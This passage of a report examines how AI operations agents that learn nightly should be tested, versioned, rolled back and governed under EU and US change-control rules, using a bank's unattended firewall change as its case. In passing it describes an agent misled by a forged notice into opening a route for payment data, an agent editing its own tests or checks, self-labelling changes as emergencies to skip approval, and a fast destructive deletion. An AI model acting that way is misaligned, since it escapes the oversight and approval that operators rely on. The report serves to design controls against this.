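If the shop froze the memory during the trial, the 1% applies to the frozen version. The result remains valid for that version, and the shop can go back to it. The runs also show that the model can handle these cases when its memory is sound. However, a trial with frozen memory doesn't test the nightly rewriting.

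If the memory changed daily during the 30-day trial, the shop tested 30 versions with ten runs each. Ten clean runs are compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. Based on all 300 runs, the average error rate across the 30 versions was probably below 1%, but this predicts the next version's error rate only if that version resembles the earlier ones.

To judge the learning itself, the shop should count nights instead of runs. Thirty nights without a harmful lesson are compatible with a true rate of up to 9.5% of nights, assuming the next day's ten runs would have exposed any harmful lesson. If the true rate were 1%, the trial would have had a 74% chance of showing no harmful lessons, but the chance of at least one in the following 90 nights would be 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%.

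A bad lesson about a single alarm can make the agent wrong almost every time that alarm fires. Its overall error rate may barely change, because it may perform as before on all the other alarms. The shop can find the affected decisions by checking the memories listed in its decision records.

The 300 runs cannot affect the limit on the damage. The shop's permissions, policy check and cap on restarts per hour are as strong as they were on the day of approval, provided the agent can't edit them.

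### Testing a lesson before using it

Each night, the shop can replay the 300 recorded cases with the new memory and compare the proposals with those of the approved version. If 290 are the same, an engineer has ten to read, and some of those will differ only because the model's choices vary from run to run. If the new memory makes the agent wrong in 2% of cases at random, 300 replays will almost certainly include at least one error, while 50 would include one only 64% of the time. If it makes the agent wrong in one case in a thousand, 300 replays will show no error about three times in four.

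A lesson about one rare alarm may affect none of the 300 cases, so the shop should also add cases for whatever the agent learned that day. It should keep some of those cases out of the agent's memory, or the agent will pass by remembering the answers.

OpenClaw, an open source AI assistant, has a test scenario in which an agent answers a question with and without a proposed memory and reports the difference. A memory that helps moves up slightly in the ranking, one that makes no difference stays pending, and one that does harm is rejected for that round. The trial cannot save anything itself. AWS's replays could also test memories this way, but customers start them by hand, while the learning agent saves new memories every day.

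The shop should compare each night's version with the approved one. Comparing it with the previous night's version lets small losses add up, as a limit on each change does. If the shop accepts any version that is at most half a percentage point worse than the last, an agent that starts at 98% correct could fall to 83% after 30 nights without failing a test.

The shop can balance learning and stability by running two copies of the agent. One would learn every night and be used to investigate and advise, with a person still reading the results. The other would make unattended repairs using an approved memory, which the shop could update once a month after a longer test. Useful lessons would reach the repair copy up to a month late, but that is also where a bad lesson would do the most harm.

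### Versions, expiry and the way back

An agent's behaviour depends on its model, instructions, tools, memory and settings, so the shop should give the combination one version number and include that number in every decision record. AWS's *Focus area 5*, part of its general guidance on agents, recommends keeping version histories of prompts, policies and model interactions, and testing agents in delivery pipelines like other software. Since August, customers have been able to describe the AWS agent's skills, instructions and memories in infrastructure-as-code files, so changes to those items can go through the same review as changes to a server. What the agent writes at night doesn't pass through these files, so the shop would have to export it and compare.

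The agent should have no write access to its own policy, its logs or the tests that decide whether a new version goes live. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows why the tests need this protection. AOI's fixed list of commands is a good example of a limit that the agent's learning does not change. In the AWS service, the store of standing directives is a weak spot because it holds instructions for later sessions and the chat agent can write to it. It is safer to treat an edit to that store as a change to production.

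Learned items also need an end date. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Designing lifecycle policies for AgentCore memory* describes an agent that repeated outdated deployment advice because its memory still held a runbook (a written repair procedure) that a newer one had replaced. The remedy it proposes is a nightly program that scores memories, merges them and deletes the weak ones. The difficulty is deciding what counts as weak:

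| Rule | What it deletes | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, for memories about alarms | Anything without an update for two weeks | Loses the lesson from the Christmas rush by mid-January, but keeps a wrong lesson about an alarm that fires daily |
| Lens, a tool for managing Kubernetes | Entries of low importance after 30 days | Keeps an important entry indefinitely, even after it stops being true |

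It makes more sense to tie a lesson's end date to whatever could make the lesson false, since neither age nor importance shows whether it is still true. When the shop releases a new version of the checkout, every lesson about the checkout should go back to "unconfirmed" until the agent has tested it again. The AWS agent already does something similar when it checks its tool lessons against the live environment.

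When a bad lesson does get through, operators first need to stop the agent. Delta Air Lines built a switch that cuts off traffic to an agent within seconds if its evaluation scores cross a threshold, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026). The switch depends on the evaluation detecting the problem, so the scores should not come from the same model with the same memory as the agent.

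Returning to an earlier version is hard. Suppose the shop discovers on night 40 that the agent learned something false on night 10. Restoring the memory from night 9 also removes 30 nights of good lessons and brings back an outdated map of the shop's systems. Deleting only the false lesson keeps the rest, but some later lessons may have been based on it. To find them, the shop needs a record of which investigations and memories each memory came from. AWS's alarm files provide part of this record because they include evidence from each investigation.

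An earlier version of the model may no longer exist. A company that runs an open model, as AOI proposes, can keep the old weights for as long as it likes, but one that rents a model depends on the provider to keep them. Restoring the agent also does not undo its changes to the infrastructure. Every server it resized and every threshold it raised in those 30 nights keeps its new setting until somebody finds the change in the decision records and decides to reverse it.

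## European and US rules on changes made by machines

In some industries, regulations determine how much control companies must keep over an agent that changes production. Banks in the European Union are among the most closely regulated.

Suppose a bank's instant transfers, which run at all hours, begin to fail at 02:40. The bank's AI agent finds a notice that the clearing service, which passes payments between banks, has switched to a backup address that the bank's firewall blocks. The agent adds a firewall rule for the new address, sends a test payment and sees transfers resume at 02:46. Nobody approves the change, and nobody looks at it until 08:30. If an attacker forged the notice, the bank has by then been sending payment data to the attacker for almost six hours.

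Several laws and standards bear on those six minutes, but only some of them bind the bank:

| Text | Status for this bank |
|---|---|
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) and Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 | Binding now |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure | Binding from 2 December 2027, if the agent is such a system |
| European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI | Not binding |
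| PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard | Binding by contract, if the system handles card data |
| NIST SP 800-53, the US catalogue of safeguards | Binding on US federal agencies, and on others only by contract |
| NIST's work on AI agents, and the joint guidance of December 2025 | Not binding |

### What EU financial law requires

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation on the computer systems of financial firms, has applied since January 2025. Article 9 requires a bank to record, test, assess, approve, carry out and verify every change to its information and communication technology (Springlex, *Article 9 Protection and prevention*). Management must also approve the change process (*Article 9, Protection And Prevention, Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*). Under the same article, the bank must be able to cut off or divide its network instantly to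 stop a problem from spreading. An agent that edits firewall rules should therefore be unable to disable that cut-off.

The detailed rules are in Article 17 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which covers all changes to software, hardware, systems and "security parameters". A firewall rule is surely one of these parameters. The article has no exemption for small changes, and the preamble warns that changes carry risks "regardless of their scale". The preamble also says that requirements should be proportionate to a firm's size and risks, so a bank can probably document a minor change more briefly than a major one. Aquilina, a deputy head at Malta's financial regulator, writes in *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* that firms must assess and test "material changes" before deployment. A new route out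 of the payment system is likely to be material by any definition.

An agent can meet some of these duties more easily than a tired engineer can. The bank has to document the purpose, scope, timing and expected outcome of each change, and an agent can record all of this before every change it makes. The bank also needs a fall-back procedure for aborting or reversing a failed change, which here could mean restoring a saved copy of the firewall's settings.

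The testing requirements are harder to meet. The regulation requires banks to test changes in a controlled manner and to keep production strictly separate from test systems. A copy of the network can show that the new rule has the intended effect on traffic, but not that the real clearing service is at the other end. The agent's test payment showed that something at that address accepts payments, but it ran in production. Article 8 allows tests there only if the bank identifies and justifies them, limits their duration and has the relevant function approve them. A canary may also count as such a test, so the bank should get approval for both methods in advance.

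The regulation also covers the agent's access. Banks must grant access by least privilege and identify every person and system that uses their information. They must limit shared accounts as far as possible and keep the user behind each action identifiable. This is difficult when an agent uses an engineer's role, as Amazon's employees said Kiro did, because the log may show the engineer's name beside a change she never saw. The regulation also forbids combinations of access rights that somebody could use to get around a control. An example is the right to change the firewall together with the right to edit the policy that limits such changes.

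Renting the agent from a vendor does not transfer these duties. The regulation refers to the bank's "full responsibility" over its technology suppliers.

### Can a program approve the change?

Article 17 requires "mechanisms to ensure the independence of the functions that approve changes" from those that request and implement them. According to the preamble, the aim is to prevent conflicts of interest and have changes evaluated objectively. The agent requested and implemented the firewall rule at 02:40. If it also decided that the rule was acceptable, the bank had no independent approval.

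Suppose the agent had first submitted the rule to a policy check. The article refers to functions, meaning parts of the organisation, and does not say that a person must approve each change. It doesn't mention programs either. A bank could argue that its security department is the approving function and that the program only applies the department's decision. For example, the department might approve in advance any outgoing rule that meets these conditions:

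- The address is on a list that the clearing service has digitally signed.
- The rule opens only the port that payments use.
- The rule expires after 12 hours.

This argument seems sound for a class of changes this narrow. The department can assess beforehand how such a rule affects the bank's security, as Article 17 also requires. The signed list would stop the forged notice, because the attacker couldn't produce the signature. Neither the agent nor the team that runs it can be allowed to edit the conditions or the list, because the same people would then control both the request and the approval.

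The argument is weaker for a broad class of changes. If the department approves "firewall changes needed to restore payments", nobody has evaluated any particular opening, and the agent decides what is needed. Article 9 requires approval for all changes, and a supervisor could also read this strictly to mean that each change needs its own approval. A bank could reply that every change in a narrow class was approved in advance, and the text supports either reading.

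A second language model is harder to defend as the approver. If the operations team runs both models, the request and the approval come from the same function, even if different companies trained the models. The bank could formally separate the functions by having its risk department run the second model, but the same forged notice might mislead both models. Also, nobody decides in advance what a model will accept, as the security department does with a policy. A second model is therefore more useful as an extra check that can block a change than as the approval the law requires.

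No financial regulator appears to have said publicly whether a policy program or a second model can be the independent approver. Aquilina lists segregation of duties and comprehensive records among DORA's requirements but does not settle that question. A bank that wants to rely on a program for approval should ask its supervisor before an inspector raises the question.

Until it has an answer, the bank can use the rules on emergency changes. Article 17 requires procedures to document, re-evaluate, assess and approve such changes "after their implementation", with adequate safeguards in the meantime. An engineer could therefore approve the 02:40 rule at 08:30. This is the clearest legal basis for an unattended repair, but the article does not define an emergency. If the agent can label its own changes as emergencies, it can skip prior approval for any change. The bank should set the criterion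 for an emergency itself, such as 5% of transfers failing for three minutes, and measure it with a system the agent can't alter.

Approval afterwards also can't prevent harm in the hours before it, but an automatic expiry limits that harm. If the rule lapses at 09:00 unless a named engineer confirms it, a forgotten mistake doesn't stay in place. If an agent makes 12 emergency changes a night and each takes 15 minutes to review, the engineer would spend three hours on reviews every morning. At that rate, the bank is using the emergency procedure for routine work and should ask for standing approval of the common cases.

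### When an operations agent is high-risk under the AI Act

The EU AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, lists AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Recital 55* bases the meaning of critical digital infrastructure on point 8 of the annex to Directive 2022/2557, an EU law on the resilience of essential services. That point covers businesses such as cloud and data-centre providers, internet exchange points and DNS services. Banking has a separate heading in the same annex, so a bank's own payment network probably does not count as critical digital infrastructure, even if its customers depend on it.

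A cloud provider is on the list, but its agent must also be a safety component. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition of that term. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. According to the preamble, a system intended solely for automation, performance optimisation or service efficiency has no safety purpose. As SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes, such a system can still qualify if its failure endangers health and safety or property.

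On 19 May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines with examples and asked for comments, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The examples for infrastructure in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* include these:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Manages trouble tickets for digital infrastructure |
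| Adjusts traffic lights to the traffic | Analyses traffic without changing anything |
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Warns grid operators of a possible outage |
| Measures pressure in a water supply | Optimises a network or predicts its load |

An agent that repairs routes and resizes databases most resembles the network optimiser, so it would normally fall outside the high-risk category. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* similarly describes that category as narrow, because a system must meet several conditions to qualify.

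The Commission excludes the outage warning from the high-risk category partly because the system doesn't act by itself and a person in the control centre decides what to do, so that argument would not cover an agent that switched the loads itself. But acting alone doesn't make a system high-risk, since a network optimiser may well adjust the network without human approval. The Commission seems to look mainly for a direct link between a failure and physical harm. It sees no such link for a forecasting system whose errors could disturb the electricity supply, and excludes it for that reason.

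Google's cooling controller is harder to classify. Its purpose was to save energy, but overheating can damage equipment. Its separate limits and fallback rules probably keep it outside the category. The Commission excludes a gas pipeline maintenance tool partly because existing safety systems work independently of it.

These are predictions about a draft. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. For an ordinary agent, the bank's main obligation under the Act is to support AI literacy among the staff who use it, while the strict rules on the night change come from financial law.

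### Logs, oversight and learning in high-risk systems

The bank could still bring the agent into the high-risk category. If it rented space in its data centre to other companies and let the agent control the fire alarms there, the agent would probably be a safety component of a listed kind of infrastructure. Under the Act, the vendor is normally the provider, which designs and assesses the system, and the bank is the deployer, which uses it. But a deployer that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties under Article 25, so the bank would have to assess the agent without having seen the internals of its model.

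The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. According to the European Union's July regulation, they were delayed until 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III because technical standards were missing and national authorities were late. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same date. A system already on the market by then does not have to meet the new requirements until its design changes significantly.

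Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that may reveal a risk or a substantial modification. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, such as data protection law, provide otherwise. A bank meets the Act's monitoring duty by following financial rules on internal governance. Neither article requires the system to explain its reasoning, so a complete log can satisfy both without showing an auditor why the agent acted.

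*Article 14* requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Oversight measures must fit the system's risks and autonomy. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems.

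DORA requires approval of every change but doesn't say that a person must give it, while the AI Act requires human oversight but not human approval of every change. An agent that controlled the fire alarms could therefore lawfully act at night without asking for approval, provided somebody could effectively oversee it. A sleeping on-call engineer may be enough if the agent acts slowly and an alert reliably wakes her, but she couldn't stop a failure like the one at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

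The Act requires a stop button to halt the system "in a safe state", which takes design work. If the agent replaces a firewall rule by deleting the old one and then adding the new one, stopping it between those steps leaves the bank with neither rule. The software has to finish the replacement or restore the old rule before it stops.

An organisation chart is not enough to prove oversight, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The article recommends naming the reviewer and specifying which decisions that person may take, what triggers intervention and how to escalate. It also recommends keeping a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

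An AI system that learns after release may undergo a substantial modification. Article 3 defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43 then requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the high-risk requirements. Providers of infrastructure systems carry out this assessment themselves. Recital 128 exempts changes that result from continued learning if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start.

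Applied to an agent with this role, the definition might work as follows:

| Change after release | Probably a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The agent saves a note that one alarm sensor reports late | No, if the provider planned for such notes and assessed their effect |
| The agent learns to dismiss alarms that resemble past false ones | Yes, unless the provider set and assessed limits on this |
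| The vendor replaces the language model | Depends on what the provider planned and whether accuracy or safety changes |
| The bank lets the agent control the sprinklers as well | Probably yes, because its purpose has grown |

It is unclear how precisely a provider must determine a change in advance. A provider cannot list every sentence an agent will write in its memory, but it can fix limits on the learning, such as which files the agent may write to, which commands it can never gain and which tests each new version must pass. AOI's unchangeable list of commands would be useful evidence of such limits, unlike a promise that the agent "improves over time". The same uncertainty affects systems already on the market in December 2027, since somebody will have to decide whether months of nightly learning amount to a significant change of design.

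Financial law already applies and may be stricter than the AI Act about an agent's learning. Article 17 of the Delegated Regulation covers all changes to software and systems, and Article 16 requires systems to be tested and approved before use and after maintenance. A memory that alters how the agent treats the firewall is arguably a change to the system. On that reading, the bank would need to test and independently approve each night's lessons before the agent used them on the payment network. The objection that memory is data, like a customer list, is weak when the data determines which commands a program runs.

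### The United States and the card industry

No single US law sets duties for an operations agent comparable to DORA's. The most detailed requirements for changes are in SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue introduced at the beginning. Federal agencies must follow it, but the bank would have to do so only if a contract required it, for example because the bank processed payments for an agency.

CM-3, the entry on configuration changes, leaves more room for unattended action than the European text because the organisation decides which types of change to control, whereas Article 17 covers them all. An agency could therefore exempt web server restarts from the procedure. Stricter versions of CM-3 add automation, including a system that blocks a change until the designated approvals arrive and, in another version, one that implements approved changes. NIST thus expects machines to carry out changes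 and enforce the approval step, which is different from giving the approval.

CM-5 limits who can make changes by requiring an organisation to define, approve and enforce physical and logical access restrictions. One optional addition, dual authorisation, requires two qualified individuals to approve and implement a change. NIST explains that both must have the skill to judge whether the change is correct, and that both are accountable for it. A policy program or a second model could hardly count as one of those individuals. An agency that adopts this addition for its firewalls therefore can't let an agent change them unattended. But NIST doesn't include dual authorisation in any of its standard sets of controls, not even the one for systems where a failure would do the most harm.

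NIST has also begun work specifically on agents. In August 2025, it proposed "overlays", which adapt the SP 800-53 controls to particular uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information on securing agents, and in February it launched an initiative on agent standards. Another part of NIST published a concept paper that month on how to identify agents and authorise their actions. The paper is directly relevant to the bank's question of whose name belongs beside the 02:40 change, but concept papers are not binding.

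In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology controls physical equipment, such as pumps or power supplies. The voluntary guidance advises operators to involve people in important decisions, build in ways to fail safely and not rely on language models for safety decisions. Its preference for human decisions is clearer than anything in DORA. It wouldn't cover the firewall rule, but it would be relevant if the agent also controlled the data centre's cooling or fire alarms.

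If the payment system handles card data, the bank must also follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), a private standard that the card companies enforce through contracts. It requires changes to network connections and firewall settings to go through change control, with a reason, a description, a record of the security impact, testing and a way to return to a secure state. It also requires documented approval by "authorized parties", and, as with Article 17, it is unclear whether a program can be one. The bank must keep audit logs for 12 months, twice the AI Act's minimum, with the latest three months immediately available. A system subject to both should follow the longer period.

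### What the bank could show an inspector

Independent approval is the hardest duty to meet when an agent acts unattended. If an inspector asks who could have refused the 02:40 change in the log, and the bank can point only to the agent, the bank has no evidence of independent approval. Assessing the security impact is also hard when the fault is new, because nobody considered that case when writing the policy. Human oversight becomes difficult if the agent acts faster than the engineer on call can respond. Controlling modifications to the agent is difficult if it learns every night, since each morning's version may need its own test and approval.

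Most of the other duties concern records, access and preparation, and the bank can meet them before the agent first acts. In the table, "EU finance" means DORA and the Delegated Regulation, which already apply to the bank. "AI Act" means duties that would apply to it from December 2027 if the agent were high-risk.

| Duty | Source | Evidence for the 02:40 change | Harder without a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
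| Record the change | EU finance; PCI DSS by contract | The decision record, with purpose, scope, timing and expected outcome saved before the change | No |
| Test it | EU finance; PCI DSS by contract | Results from a copy of the network, and prior approval for the live test payment | Somewhat, if the fault occurs only in production |
| Assess its security impact | EU finance; PCI DSS by contract | The security department's written assessment of this class of rule, and the policy result | Yes, for new kinds of fault |
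| Independent approval | EU finance | The department's signed approval of the class, and permissions showing that the agent's team can't edit it | Yes; no regulator appears to have accepted a program as approver |
| Approve emergency changes afterwards | EU finance | The engineer's name, time and decision at 08:30, and the measurements that met the emergency criterion | No, but any harm has already begun |
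| Prepare a fall-back | EU finance; PCI DSS by contract | The saved firewall settings, and the date of the last rehearsal | Somewhat, if the reversal needs an engineer |
| Identify the user and limit access | EU finance | The agent's own account, its permissions that night and the latest six-monthly review | No |
| Protect the logs | EU finance | Fingerprints held outside the bank, synchronised clocks and alarms for missing logs | No |
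| Review firewall rules every six months | EU finance | The reviewer's decision to keep or remove the rule | No |
| Keep logs | AI Act, at least six months; PCI DSS, 12 months | A record retrieved on request from the oldest month | No |
| Human oversight | AI Act | The engineer on call, her authority, the alarm she received and a timed test of the stop button | Yes, if the agent acts within seconds |
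| Control substantial modification | AI Act | The provider's list of planned changes, and test results comparing that night's version with the assessed one | Yes, if the agent learns every night |
| Dual authorisation | NIST CM-5, optional; not binding on the bank | The names of two qualified people who approved and implemented the change | Yes; an unattended change cannot meet it |
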